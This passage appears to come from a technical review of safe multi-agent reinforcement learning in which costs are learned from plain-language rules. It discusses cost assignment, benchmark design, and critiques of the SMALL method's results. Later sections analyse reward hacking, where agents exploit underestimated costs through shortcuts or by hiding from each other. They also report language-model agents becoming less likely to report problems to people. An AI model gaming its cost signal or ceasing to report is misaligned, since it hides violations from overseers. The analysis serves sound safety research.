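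Assigning the cost to both cars means that either can avoid it by waiting. The team does equally well whether the main-road car always lets the merging car in or the merging car always waits. Training could therefore produce the reverse of the rule with no collisions.

Here are three ways to assign the cost, with the merging car's share first and the main-road car's second:

| What happens | Collision charged to both | Collision charged to the main-road car | Failure to yield charged, and collision charged to both |
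|---|---|---|---|
| Main-road car yields | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Merging car has to brake | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 1 |
| They collide | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 2 |

If each car learns from its own cost, penalising only the main-road car for a collision pushes the pair towards the right order, because the merging car gains nothing by waiting. But this gives the merging car no reason to brake when the other driver makes a mistake, although most people would want it to. The cost in the last column keeps the merging car's incentive to brake and penalises the main-road car for forcing its way through, which the collision count does not include.

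How much this division matters depends on the training method. If every agent were trained on the team's total cost, assigning a cost of 1 to each car would have the same effect as assigning 2 to one car. SMALL's stated objective uses the total, but the method also trains a separate cost estimate for each agent from that agent's own predicted cost. If an agent's updates rely on that estimate, training does little to discourage actions that raise other agents' costs. For example, a robot could park on the only dry route and force another robot through water without incurring any cost itself.

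Assigning costs by role requires a program that can determine which car is merging, from which side, and when its duty to yield begins. The designer can't permanently label one car as the one that yields, because the roles change from one junction to the next. Roles can also conflict. If four cars reach a crossroads at the same time under the rule "yield to the car on your right", every car has to yield and none can move. No individual car should incur a cost for this, so the designer needs another rule to break the tie.

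### Dividing a team's cost by influence

Some rules don't assign the duty to a particular agent. Zheng and colleagues trained three robots to push a package past obstacles under the rule that the package must never touch one. They wrote the rule as a temporal-logic formula that also measures how severe a violation is. The team receives a penalty only when the violation becomes worse than at any earlier point in the episode.

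The method then divides each charge among the robots according to their influence, which is how much a small change in each robot's push would have changed the violation over the whole episode. If the charge is 0.1 and the three robots' influences are 4, 1 and 1, their shares are 4/6, 1/6 and 1/6. Multiplying each share by the charge and by the number of robots gives them charges of 0.2, 0.05 and 0.05, which still average 0.1. The team's cost before this division determines λ, so dividing the charge differently doesn't relax the limit.

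With one obstacle, the robots using Zheng and colleagues' method delivered the package without a breach in 35.6 per cent of test runs. Four versions that penalised every robot equally succeeded in between 0 and 5.6 per cent. The best of these kept the package clear of the obstacle in 75 per cent of runs but reached the goal in only 8 per cent. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to equal penalties pushing all the robots to correct their course at once, when one should steer and the others should keep pushing forward. With three obstacles, their method's success rate fell to 3.5 per cent.

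Dividing costs among agents by influence brought no clear benefit in another task, although the paper's summary of the results presents it as a success for the method. Six agents controlled traffic entering a city centre, under a limit on how many vehicles it could hold. One equal-share version completed 79 per cent as many trips as agents trained with no limit, compared with 71 per cent for the influence-based method, and both almost eliminated overcrowding. However, another equal-share version, which adjusted λ differently, didn't reduce overcrowding at all.

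Influence also differs from responsibility. The calculation measures only the size of a robot's influence, not its direction, so a robot that pushes hard to steer the package away from an obstacle can be assigned a large share of the cost. At the junction, the merging car's speed may affect a collision as much as the main-road car's speed. Dividing the cost by influence would then give the two cars about equal shares, although only one had to yield. Zheng and colleagues mention earlier work that comes closer to assigning roles by dividing the duty to avoid collisions unequally, according to risk or the scene.

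Some teams learn well without dividing credit among their members. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained groups of up to nine language-model agents on one collective score. On a test of mathematical proofs, the trained model scored 39.0 per cent working as a group and 23.8 per cent working alone. By contrast, *COSAC* (2026) found individual credit most useful when a team's reward depended on its members agreeing on the correct answer, although that experiment used only ten questions. Both studies concern rewards for success, so they are weak evidence about penalties for breaking rules.

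Zarov and colleagues also found a possible drawback. As training went on, their agents kept refusing to take harmful actions but, in two of three test scenarios, became less likely to report problems to people. They suspect this was because nothing in training rewarded reporting, though their experiments don't establish the cause. If a rule gives each agent a duty such as reporting, the designer should check whether each agent performs it, separately from the team's score.

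### Writing costs for the whole team

A language model can write a cost function that covers several agents. *LERO* (2025) described using language models to assign credit within teams as a significant research gap, but work on it has since grown. In *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, Urgun and Gungor (2026) had a language model write reward programs for cooperating agents. The gains were largest in environments where interactions between agents created bottlenecks.

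A later system, *GARDEN* (Urgun, 2026), gives the program the joint state before and after each step, all the agents' actions and a small memory, and the program returns a separate value for each agent. A cost program with these inputs could count the robots in the corridor, record the order in which they entered, and assign the cost to the last one to enter. That seems fair unless the last robot entered just as another was leaving and that other robot then stopped. The person who gave the rule should decide cases like this before training.

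GARDEN raised the average win rate in two simulated battles from 51.0 to 89.9 per cent, in scenarios that the language model hadn't seen when it wrote the program. But Urgun selected programs by task performance, with no safety rule. The results show that a language model can write signals that help a team win, but not that it would assign blame as a person would.

Another approach, used in *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (2025), is to have a language model rank situations separately for each agent and to train individual rewards on these rankings. If the model ranks the same two situations inconsistently, the reward tends towards zero. This limits the damage from unreliable rankings of progress towards a goal. But if a designer used the method to learn costs, situations with inconsistent rankings would get a cost near zero, and agents could treat them as permitted.

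Temporal logic can state a group rule without assigning blame. The corridor rule has to hold at every step, so it becomes

G(number of robots in the corridor ≤ 2)

*Multirobot Coordination with Counting Temporal Logics* (Sahin, Nilsson and Ozay, 2018) develops languages for rules about a team's collective behaviour, and a method that plans a path for each robot so that the team follows the rule. The basic method guarantees this only if the robots move in step. In the corridor, for example, a plan in which one robot enters as another leaves would break the rule if the robot leaving were late. An adapted version of the method produces plans that tolerate delays up to a known limit.

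**Explicit agreements.** The robots could instead share two permits and enter the corridor only while holding one. This turns the group rule into an individual one, "Do not enter the corridor without a permit", which a robot can follow without seeing the others. SMALL could also check compliance from each robot's own description, as long as the description includes whether the robot holds a permit. The system would have to ensure that there are never more than two permits and handle the case where a robot breaks down while holding one.

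Agreements that agents negotiate for themselves need more caution. Two cars might agree that the merging car always waits, which is safe and predictable but breaks the rule. In Zarov and colleagues' system, an agent could also act on an agreement that another agent has already cancelled, because it sees new messages only at its next turn. A designer can let agents choose among arrangements that all satisfy the rule, but shouldn't let them renegotiate the rule.

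For the corridor, counting the robots during training and using a permit system in operation would probably be enough. The junction needs costs assigned by role, while dividing costs by influence suits the package better. A team may need several of these methods at once. Zheng and colleagues' method allows for this by keeping each robot's individual limits separate from the team's shared limit, so a robot's share of the team's cost can't cancel out a breach of its own limits.

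### What a test of group rules would need

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark mainly covers local constraints and constraints between pairs of agents. They suggest adding rules about team formations, shared resources and traffic flow, and testing larger groups. The benchmark could also include pairs of situations that look the same to each robot but differ for the team, such as the corridor example with one hidden robot and with three. A method that gives both situations the same cost per robot can't have learned the rule.

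The test should also vary the number of agents, including team sizes that didn't appear in training. It should report each agent's cost as well as the total, and count failures to yield that don't end in a collision. It also needs to measure task success and compliance in the same run. When Zheng and colleagues trained four robots to travel as a connected group, one equal-share version stayed connected in 90 per cent of runs but reached the destination in only 13 per cent.

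That task could form part of such a benchmark, but someone would have to write the sentences, and the obvious ones are ambiguous. Zheng and colleagues count the group as connected if every robot can be reached through a chain of links, each no longer than 3.325 metres. Four robots in a line, three metres apart, meet this condition even though the first and last are nine metres apart. They have followed the rule "stay in contact with one another" if messages can pass down the line, but someone who told them to "stay close together" might think they had broken that rule.

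## Testing the learned cost against the human constraint

Only the person who gave the rule can say whether four robots in a line count as "close together". A test of a learned cost therefore needs human judgments, but neither Lou and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues reported any.

### Choosing and labelling the cases

The person who gave the rule should judge a set of cases, and so should several people who know only the sentence. They work separately, and each answers "breach", "no breach" or "can't tell". The rule-giver's answers define the intended constraint. The other answers help to explain why a learned cost fails to match it:

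- If everyone gives the same verdict, the case is clear, and a model that gives a different one has made a mistake.
- If the other people agree with one another but not with the rule-giver, the sentence conveys the wrong constraint and needs rewriting. A model that follows it has read it as most people would.
- If the other people disagree among themselves, the sentence leaves the case open. The tester should then record which verdict the model gives, as well as whether the rule-giver would accept it.

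It helps to show people a recording of the behaviour first, and then the text description that the model receives. If they see a breach in the recording but can't find it in the text, the descriptor has left something out, and a better language model won't fix that.

Randomly chosen cases rarely test an exception, so the tester should write pairs of cases that differ only in whether the exception applies. For "keep left unless overtaking", both cases could show a car in the middle lane with a faster car stuck behind it. In one case the car is level with a lorry in the left lane, and in the other the left lane is empty. Under all three readings of Rule 264, only the car beside the empty lane is breaking the rule. A model should get credit for a pair only if it judges both cases correctly. If cases were scored separately, a model that flags every car outside the left lane would get half of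 them right.

Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, vary the context of robot instructions in a similar way. Picking up a chainsaw to cut a table leg may be right for a demolition robot but wrong for a robot butler clearing the table. They acknowledge that in their automatically generated cases, the instruction alone often reveals the answer. For example, "Grab the chainsaw and swing it around" is a bad idea almost anywhere. Both halves of a pair should therefore describe the agent's own action in the same words.

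**Reworded and negated rules.** If the rule-giver confirms that a new wording means the same as the original, every verdict should stay the same. Negation needs more care because the opposite of a ban can be either a permission or a command. A robot can't break a permission by staying away, but it can break a command that way:

| Rule | Robot inside the bay | Robot outside the bay |
|---|---|---|
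| "Keep out of the loading bay" | Breach | No breach |
| "Robots may enter the loading bay" | No breach | No breach |
| "Stay inside the loading bay" | No breach | Breach |

A model that mainly matches topics will tend to give all three rules the same verdicts, so these six cases would be a quick test of whether SMALL's encoder fails to distinguish a ban from a command about the same place.

The three motorway situations used earlier to compare readings of Rule 264 can also show which reading a model applies, because each reading gives a different pattern of verdicts. The tester should repeat the situations with different speeds and descriptions. If the pattern keeps changing, the model is not applying any one reading consistently, and agents trained on its costs will receive contradictory penalties.

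### Missed violations and false alarms

Suppose people judge 1,000 states of an environment and find 50 violations. The model flags 45 states, and 30 of those flags are right.

| | Model flags a violation | Model does not flag one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Permitted | 15 | 935 | 950 |
| Total | 45 | 955 | 1,000 |

The model classifies 965 states correctly. Its accuracy of 96.5 per cent is only slightly higher than the 95 per cent a model would score by never flagging anything. The table also shows that the model misses 20 of the 50 violations, or 40 per cent. It wrongly flags 15 of the 950 permitted states, or 1.6 per cent, and these false alarms make up a third of all its flags.

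Neither problem shows in the total number of flags. If each flag adds a penalty of 1, the model gives a total penalty of 45 where the correct total is 50, so someone who checked only the total against the budget would think the learned cost was about right. But the agents would get no penalty for 40 per cent of their violations, and a third of their penalties would be for behaviour that the person allows.

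If the learned cost can take any value, the tester should also decide, before looking at the results, how small a cost counts as missing a violation. SMALL multiplies its violation flag by a similarity score, so it can flag a violation correctly and still assign it a cost near zero. If 10 of the 30 correctly flagged violations had a cost too small to influence the agents, the share of missed violations would rise to 60 per cent.

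Fifty violations is also a small sample. With 20 missed out of 50, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 28 to 54 per cent. Narrowing the interval requires more violations, and since random sampling is a slow way to collect rare cases, it makes sense to search for them deliberately. Suppose the tester collects 500 violations and 500 permitted states, and the model makes errors at the same rates as before. Its accuracy falls to 79 per cent, while the share of its flags that are correct rises from 67 to 97 per cent. The miss rate and the false-alarm rate stay the same, provided the added cases are typical of their kind, so these are the two figures to report.

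The right balance between missed violations and false alarms depends on the rule, and a single combined score hides that balance. In Lou and colleagues' grid-world experiments, tuning the encoder raised its F1 score, which combines the share of violations caught with the share of alarms that are correct, from 87.0 to 93.7 per cent. Most of this gain came from catching more violations. The miss rate fell from 13.4 to 2.0 per cent, while the share of alarms that were correct rose only from 87.4 to 89.8 per cent. These figures all measure agreement with the coded cost.

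### Counting violations with a model judge

People can't label every state that a team visits during a long evaluation, so a tester may want a language model to count the violations. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explains how to correct such a count using a smaller set of cases that people have labelled. The paper is about models that grade other models' answers, but its method works for any yes-or-no judge.

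The correction uses two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of true violations that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of permitted states that it correctly leaves alone. The estimated violation rate is then

(share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the table above, sensitivity is 30/50 = 0.6 and specificity is 935/950 = 0.984. The judge flags 4.5 per cent of states, and the formula gives the true rate of 5 per cent.

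Suppose the agents train further and the judge flags only 2 per cent of their states. If its sensitivity and specificity are unchanged, the formula gives a true violation rate of 0.7 per cent, a much larger improvement than the fall in flags suggests. But the agents may have drifted towards the kinds of violation that the judge misses. If its sensitivity has fallen to 0.1, a flag rate of 2 per cent corresponds to a true rate of 5 per cent, so the agents haven't improved at all. Because the flag rate is the same in both situations, someone has to label new cases from the trained agents to find out which one is true.

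Comparing two teams has the same difficulty, because cars trained with a penalty may get into different situations from cars trained without one, and one set may be harder to judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends against using one set of labelled cases for several models by default. It also warns that when two models are nearly tied, even modest remaining bias can make the worse one look better. A tester should therefore label separate cases for each team and report confidence intervals for the judge's error rates.

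In one example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labelled cases are enough to narrow the confidence interval for the true rate to less than 10 percentage points. They suggest first labelling a small pilot set, with perhaps ten cases of each kind, and using it to decide how to divide the rest. With the error rates in the table above, the best split under their variance formula is about five permitted cases for every violation, because false alarms among the many permitted states distort the total more than misses do. But the miss rate of a learned cost also matters separately, and measuring it requires many labelled violations.

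Lee and colleagues assume that people agree about the labels or that a fixed procedure has settled their disagreements. When a rule is ambiguous, settling those disagreements is a large part of the work. The rule-giver's verdict can serve as the label, but the tester should report error rates separately for clear and open cases. Missing half the violations in clear cases is a more basic failure than missing half in open cases, where the model may have learned a different reading of the rule.

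### A comparison with human votes on robot behaviour

Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind collected human judgements for their ASIMOV benchmark, which tests how models judge whether an instruction to a robot or a person is undesirable, or whether it breaks a robot's constitution. People voted on the cases, giving 1,140 labels across the test sets. With the best set of rules, the model's verdicts matched the human labels 84.3 per cent of the time. The model did worse with rules written by people and with no rules. Automatically revising one generated set of rules raised agreement from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent.

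This evidence is encouraging, but the human labels record whether people found an instruction undesirable, not whether they thought it broke the rules. A mismatch between the model's judgement and the labels could mean that the model misread a rule, or that it read the rules correctly but none of them covered the case. Anyone testing a learned cost should ask people both whether a manoeuvre is undesirable and whether it breaks a rule. If they say that it breaks no rule but shouldn't happen, the rules need to change. Sermanet and colleagues also point out that desirability is subjective and varies with context, which is why they used votes.

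Their check has the model give a reason for flagging a violation and cite the rule broken. This is worth copying because a person can then see whether the model applied the rule they had in mind. In one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro flags an instruction to leave a kitchen with the stove still on, gives the fire hazard as its reason and cites the rule about identifying hazards. The stated reason may not be how the model reached its verdict, but if the model correctly flags a violation and cites the wrong rule, it may get the next case wrong.

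### SMALL's results

Wang and colleagues tested SMALL on LaMaSafe, a set of simulated environments they built for rules in ordinary language. LaMaSafe-Grid is the grid world with lava, water and grass. In LaMaSafe-Goal, robots cross a floor to reach targets while avoiding obstacles, and LaMaSafe-Highway is the driving simulator. They added SMALL to MAPPO and HAPPO, two standard methods for training teams, and compared the results with MAPPO and HAPPO alone. The agents trained without SMALL also got the rule's embedding as an input, but they received no penalty for breaking the rule.

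The published figures in numbers come from one task, in which two simulated four-legged robots called Ants move around the easiest layout of LaMaSafe-Goal. The violations in this table are coded costs, averaged over three training runs with different random seeds:

| Version | Reward | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| HAPPO alone | 12.5 ± 2.4 | 22.4 ± 4.0 |
| SMALL with HAPPO | 11.6 ± 2.1 | 5.8 ± 4.2 |
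| SMALL with random rule embeddings | 13.9 ± 2.7 | 34.5 ± 5.8 |
| SMALL without tuning the encoder | 6.3 ± 3.4 | 10.5 ± 3.9 |
| SMALL without the language model | 12.5 ± 2.5 | 10.8 ± 3.7 |
| SMALL without the descriptor | 7.9 ± 3.1 | 9.6 ± 4.0 |
| SMALL without the violation flag in the cost formula | 5.1 ± 1.5 | 4.8 ± 1.1 |

SMALL reduced violations by 74 per cent and reward by 7 per cent. If the ± figures are standard deviations across the three runs, the fall in violations is probably not due to chance, but the difference in reward could easily be. In the grid world, too, violations were much lower with SMALL and rewards were about the same. On the motorway, violations fell under all four rules, especially Rules 264 and 267, but rewards were 10 to 15 per cent lower in some cases. Wang and colleagues state that violations did not reach zero and that the method offers no formal guarantee.

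The published description of the rewards can't be quite right. It defines each robot's reward as minus its distance from the target, so no total could be above zero, yet all the totals in the table are positive. The experiment must have used a different formula, which anyone trying to reproduce the results would need to know.

The baseline, HAPPO without a cost, has no incentive to avoid blue circles, so the main result shows only that SMALL's learned cost works better than no cost. A fixed penalty for approaching blue circles that did not depend on the sentence might have done just as well.

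The experiment with random embeddings was meant to rule out such explanations. Wang and colleagues replaced each rule's embedding with a random vector of the same length and concluded from the extra violations that SMALL's success comes from understanding language. However, SMALL uses the rule's embedding twice, once to tell the agents which rule applies and once to calculate the cost. A random vector with hundreds of entries is nearly at right angles to almost any other vector, so its similarity to a description of the agent's surroundings will usually be close to 0. Multiplying the violation flag by that similarity leaves almost no cost. The agents with random embeddings therefore probably learned with hardly any penalty, which would explain why they broke the rule often.

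A better control would use the embedding and text of a real but irrelevant rule, such as one about speed. The agents would still receive meaningful language, so the tester could see whether violations depend on which rule they are given.

Lou and colleagues separated the two uses in their single-agent experiment by replacing their BERT encoder with an LSTM, an older kind of network. The LSTM's embeddings predicted costs so badly that training collapsed. But when the agent learned from the coded cost instead, and used the LSTM's embedding only to identify which rule applied, it performed very well. So an embedding can be good enough for an agent to distinguish rules but still be useless for calculating a cost.

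### What the ablations can show

Among the ablations, experiments that each remove one part of a system to see what it contributes, removing the violation flag from SMALL's cost formula had the clearest effect. The agents' reward fell by more than half, while violations changed little. This fits the idea that similarity alone penalises permitted behaviour on the same topic as the rule, which makes the agents timid. A count of violations can't measure such false alarms, since this version had the fewest violations in the table but was close to useless at its task.

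The other ablations are harder to interpret. Removing the tuning, the language model or the descriptor raised average violations from 5.8 to around 10, but with three runs each and spreads of about 4, none of these increases is clearly larger than chance variation. Wang and colleagues may be right that every part helps, and more runs would settle the question.

Two of the ablations also seem to be the same experiment. The published paper describes one as removing the language model that checks for violations and the other as removing the violation flag from the formula. That model's only output is the flag, so both changes should leave only the similarity score. Yet one version had a reward of 12.5 with 10.8 violations, and the other had a reward of 5.1 with 4.8 violations. In the 2024 preprint, Wang and colleagues describe removing the "decoder" language model, a term they use both for the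 model that checks for violations and for the one that condenses the rule. If that ablation also removed the summary, this may explain the gap. The summarising step, where an exception can be lost, would then matter more than the published labels imply.

The two versions of the paper also name different models for the violation flag. The preprint names Llama3-8B, while the published version names Qwen3-0.6B, which is less than a tenth of the size. Changing the model should change the results at least slightly, but the figures for SMALL and all four ablations are identical in both versions when rounded to one decimal place. The published table most likely contains results from the earlier experiments. If so, it provides no evidence about how well Qwen3-0.6B detects violations.

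In the preprint, the coded cost for LaMaSafe-Goal includes only contact with blue hazards. The published version describes costs for hazards or vases, depending on the rule, and for collisions between robots. The numbers are the same in both versions, so the 5.8 violations in the table probably don't include collisions or broken vases.

### Training on the coded cost

The preprint contains a comparison that the published version leaves out. Wang and colleagues trained teams of four Ants in the hardest layout with MAPPO-Lagrange and HAPPO-Lagrange, which penalise agents using the coded cost. SMALL's violations settled at a similar level. Most versions of SMALL did about as well as the teams trained on the coded cost or slightly worse, and some occasionally did better.

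This comparison is stronger evidence than the one with unpenalised agents, because it shows that SMALL's learned cost can replace the hand-written cost in this environment without much loss. But it covers only one layout, and it gives little evidence about the intended constraint, because the coded cost applies the same one-metre limit to every rule.

Wang and colleagues guess that SMALL sometimes did better because its learned cost may wrongly accept some risky but rewarding actions, such as moving close to a hazard, and so encourage bolder behaviour. They suggest that this reflects an excellent grasp of the instructions. I find that hard to accept, because a cost that lets agents break a rule for a higher reward has missed violations.

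Lou and colleagues proposed the opposite explanation for a similar result. Their single agent sometimes broke fewer rules than agents trained on the coded cost, and they suspect that false alarms made it more cautious. Both explanations are plausible. Neither paper gives a table of missed violations and false alarms for each of these environments, which would show which kind of error was more common.

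In the easy and medium layouts of the preprint's tests with four Ants, the violations of agents trained without a penalty also began to level off, especially with HAPPO. Wang and colleagues suggest that having the rule's embedding as an input helped these agents, but nothing in training connected the embedding with hazards or rewarded the agents for obeying the rule. They may instead have learned more direct routes and spent less time near the hazards.

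### What the rules in LaMaSafe test

The preprint's appendix lists the rules for the grid world and the robot floor. All 83 grid-world rules allow the robots to walk on lava and grass but forbid water and collisions. Their wording varies little, and one sentence, "You can step on lava and grass, but not water", appears three times with an identically worded warning about collisions.

The descriptor reports a robot on lava as being on a hazard tile, with the words "Hazard detected!", so these rules usefully test whether the language model can work out from their wording that this hazard is allowed. But no rule in the list allows water and forbids lava, so a cost function that ignored the wording and always penalised water would get every case right, apart from collisions.

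False alarms about lava would also be hard to notice in the results. A robot earns 3 points for finding a ball at the start of an episode, and the reward falls by 0.01 per time step. A robot that took a 30-step detour to avoid permitted lava would lose only 0.3 points per ball, and its violation count would not change.

One layout, One-Path, doesn't seem to fit the printed rules. Lava fills the whole grid except for a single safe path. Every rule allows lava and the layout contains no water, so the robots can break a rule only by colliding. Yet Wang and colleagues report that SMALL reduced violations by a large margin there too. Either all the violations were collisions, or the experiment used rules or checks that the preprint doesn't list.

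The 86 rules for LaMaSafe-Goal are the ones about blue circles, and each is followed by a warning about collisions. The first 50 name the circles or other blue, round objects. The other 36 are figurative, such as "Steer clear of the quiet lakes of the air" and "The robots must not chase after fallen stars".

The literal rules could have provided a good test of meaning, because their requirements differ. At least six forbid only contact, for example by requiring "a no-contact policy". At least six others require distance, such as "a safe buffer zone", and several more forbid entering the circles. Because all the rules share a one-metre limit, a model that recognised these differences would score no better than one that reduced every sentence to "avoid blue circles".

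A different problem with the figurative rules is that a language model can interpret them without understanding the metaphor. Someone who had never seen the simulator couldn't know that a "fallen star" is a blue circle. A model that knows the environment contains blue hazards can work this out by elimination, since there is little else on the floor to avoid. That may be a reasonable way to interpret an odd instruction. Adding yellow circles and blue squares would make the test harder. So would a reversed rule such as "Rest beside the quiet lakes of the air", which a model that works by elimination might still treat as a ban. Neither version of the paper reports separate results for literal and figurative rules.

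The rules used to tune the encoder may also overlap with those used in the experiments. Wang and colleagues say the two sets are distinct, but the preprint's example of a tuning triplet pairs "Robots must steer clear of any blue circles in the area" with "Avoid all objects that resemble blue circular shapes", the first two sentences on the printed list for LaMaSafe-Goal. The example may only be an illustration. A new test should keep some wordings out of both the tuning and the agents' training, and report results on those alone.

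The published version has no appendix or rule lists, so readers can't tell whether Wang and colleagues changed the rules. Its description of LaMaSafe-Goal mentions a cost for hitting vases when the rule calls for it, but none of the 86 printed rules mentions a vase. The researchers may have written new rules, or the cost may never have applied.

The lower violation counts are still good evidence that SMALL can recognise one familiar prohibition in many wordings, which matters because users won't phrase a rule the same way every time. But almost every rule in the two printed lists has one expected answer, which the programmers chose beforehand, so lower counts on these lists can't show that SMALL picks the intended reading when a sentence has several.

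LaMaSafe-Highway is a more promising place to test that, since Rule 264 has an exception and several defensible readings. The published paper doesn't define when the simulator considers a car to be overtaking, so violations could fall under any of the three readings, or because the cars hardly ever overtake. A car that stays behind a lorry at 25 metres per second earns 0.6 per time step, compared with 1.0 at 30 metres per second, and never breaks the rule under any reading. To find out what the cars learned from the sentence, someone could place them beside two lorries 200 metres apart, record whether they overtake and whether they return to the left lane between the lorries, and ask the person who gave the rule if that was what they wanted.

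## How training exploits errors in the learned cost

People test a learned cost on situations written or recorded beforehand, but training then changes which situations the agents get into. It moves them towards behaviour with high reward and low predicted cost, which includes high-reward violations that the cost model misses. A missed violation that was rare in the test can therefore become the agents' normal behaviour, even though the cost model hasn't changed.

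### A shortcut with too low a cost

Suppose warehouse robots can reach the packing station by two routes. The safe route earns a reward of 10 per journey and breaks no rule. A shortcut earns 12 but passes dangerously close to people, and the person who gave the rule would put its cost at 10. Its learned cost is 1. The cost budget is 2 per journey, and for now the Lagrange multiplier λ stays at 0.78.

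| | Safe route | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 10 | 12 |
| True cost | 0 | 10 |
| Learned cost | 0 | 1 |
| Reward − 0.78 × learned cost | 10 | 11.2 |
| Reward − 0.78 × true cost | 10 | 4.2 |

Under the true cost, the robots could take the shortcut on at most one journey in five, which would bring their average cost to the budget of 2, but under the learned cost they can take it every time. With a predicted cost of 1 and a step size of 0.01, normal training would also lower λ from 0.78 by 0.01 per round, so it would reach zero after 78 rounds. The cost in the training log would then be half the budget, while the true cost was five times the budget.

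A test before training could easily have failed to show this. If untrained robots take the shortcut on one journey in 100, the learned cost leaves out 9 on that journey, or 0.09 per journey on average, which looks negligible against a budget of 2. After training, the robots take the shortcut on every journey, so the learned cost leaves out 9 each time. In general, if trained agents get into each situation at most k times as often as the tested agents did, the average amount left out can grow by a factor of at most k, which is 100 here. Nobody knows k before training, and no value of k covers a situation that never came up in the test.

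The share of violations that the learned cost scores too low can rise even when training has not exploited the error. Suppose that 1,000 test journeys contain 90 ordinary breaches, which the learned cost scores correctly, and ten shortcuts, which it scores too low. It therefore scores 10 per cent of the violations too low. If training eliminates the ordinary breaches and the robots still take ten shortcuts per 1,000 journeys, that share rises to 100 per cent, even though there are 90 fewer violations. Training has exploited the error only if the missed cost per journey also rises.

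Groups of agents can find errors that a single agent could not. In the winding corridor, for example, three robots incur no cost under SMALL's method if none can see the others. Training then encourages them to stay out of one another's sight, which does not help them keep to the limit of two robots and may make collisions at the bends more likely.

### Choosing the lowest of many estimates

This is a form of reward hacking, in which agents improve the number they train on while what it is meant to measure gets worse. The agents don't have to intend this or know that the number is wrong. It can happen whenever a process uses imperfect estimates to pick the best of several options.

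Imagine ten routes that earn the same reward and all have a true cost of 5. The learned cost of each has a random error, drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A test across all ten routes would find no overall bias, but training favours the route with the lowest predicted cost. That lowest prediction is about 3.5 on average with ten routes, and about 2.5 with 100. A wider search therefore makes the chosen route look safer, though its true cost is still 5.

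Accurate costs at each step don't fully remove the problem, because agents also learn to estimate the future cost of their actions, and those estimates can be too low. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies these underestimates as a key factor behind violations during training, and reports far fewer violations with a method designed to control underestimation.

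Shmueli and Shperberg prove exactly how such errors add up. Their agents train mostly inside a learned simulator, which predicts both the coded cost of each step and what happens next. The difference between real and predicted cost is a discounted sum of the errors in those two kinds of prediction, averaged over the situations that the agents reach in the real system. SMALL's agents don't train in a learned simulator, so for them only the errors in the cost itself would remain:

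true total − predicted total = E[ Σ γ^t (c_t − ĉ_t) ]

Here c_t is the true cost at step t and ĉ_t is the learned cost. The sum includes only situations that the trained agents reach, so the learned cost's accuracy in other situations doesn't affect it. Missed violations and false alarms cancel in the sum, so the learned cost can be wrong even when the sum is zero.

Shmueli and Shperberg found that their simulator predicted too little cost in 17 of 18 runs. In the two settings with a normally adjusted λ, the shortfall was about a third. Their other measurements suggest a cause other than exploitation. In a simulated battle, the average error in the predicted cost of a single step was less than 1 per cent of the real cost, and the simulator's main errors were in predicting what would happen next. It made similar errors for agents trained without a penalty, so pressure to lower the predicted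 cost can't be the whole explanation.

### Differences between rewards and costs

Research on flawed rewards applies directly if λ is fixed, because the agents then maximise a single score, the reward minus λ times the learned cost. The error in that score is λ times the missed cost. For the shortcut, this is 0.78 × 9, or 7.0, the difference between 11.2 and 4.2 in the table.

A learned cost like SMALL's can't fall below zero, so at worst it misses the whole cost of a violation, whereas a learned reward may have no upper limit. Agents well within their cost budget also gain nothing by lowering their predicted cost further, so they have no reason to seek out missed violations unless those violations raise their reward. If the shortcut earned 9 instead of 12, the same error would do no harm, because the robots would prefer the safe route anyway.

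λ also changes during training, which can correct some errors. Shmueli and Shperberg train their agents on predicted costs but adjust λ using the real cost of complete episodes. Applied to the shortcut, this would raise λ by 0.01 × (10 − 2), or 0.08, in every round in which the robots took it. Starting from 0.78, λ would pass 2 after 16 rounds, and the safe route would score higher. From then on λ would fall by 0.02 in each round on the safe route, so the robots would return to the shortcut about one round in five. Their average true cost would be 2, as the budget requires.

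This repair also increases the penalty for false alarms. At a λ of 2, the robots would give up a permitted manoeuvre that earned an extra 1.5 but had a learned cost of 1. They would have kept it at a λ of 0.78.

The repair also fails if the learned cost misses a violation completely. Shmueli and Shperberg construct an example in which an agent chooses between a safe action, whose reward and cost are both 0, and an unsafe one, whose reward and true cost are both 1. The budget is 0. The learned cost of both actions is 0, so λ times the learned cost stays 0 however high λ rises. The agent keeps choosing the unsafe action, and λ grows forever.

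Both kinds of error can occur in SMALL. Raising λ could make up for a low similarity score, but not for a breach that the language model misses. Because SMALL trains without access to the true cost, it would have no signal that λ should be higher.

Wang and colleagues conjecture that SMALL's learned cost accepts some risky but rewarding actions. If so, its agents may have exploited that cost. Wang and colleagues don't specify whether SMALL beat the agents trained on the coded cost on reward or on violations. The conjecture is plausible if SMALL's agents earned more and broke more rules, in which case the risky actions worked like the shortcut. But accepting risky actions can't explain why SMALL did better if its agents broke fewer rules. Plotting reward, predicted cost and coded violations over training would help settle this. Exploitation would appear as a rise in both reward and violations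 while the predicted cost stayed low.

### When false alarms make agents too cautious

Now suppose the shortcut is harmless, with a true cost of 0, but the learned cost is 10. At a λ of 0.78 the shortcut scores 4.2, so the robots take the other route and lose 2 per journey. No violation occurs, so nobody has an obvious reason to investigate.

Training also makes this error harder to detect. Once the robots have abandoned the shortcut, their new journeys contain no false alarms about it, so the learned cost looks more accurate than it did before training. As agents train, missed violations that increase their reward become more common in their behaviour, while false alarms that bring a penalty become rarer. False alarms are therefore easier to find in recordings from early in training, or from agents trained without a penalty.

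SMALL without its violation flag probably suffered from such false alarms, since it had few violations but less than half the usual reward. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* provides more evidence, because its method deliberately makes a language model write an overcautious cost function. The researchers added the method to three existing algorithms and trained single agents on 17 tasks, using recordings from which they had removed all unsafe data. With one algorithm, the average cost fell from 10.7 to 0.6, where 1 or less counts as safe, but the average reward also fell, from 0.50 to 0.14.

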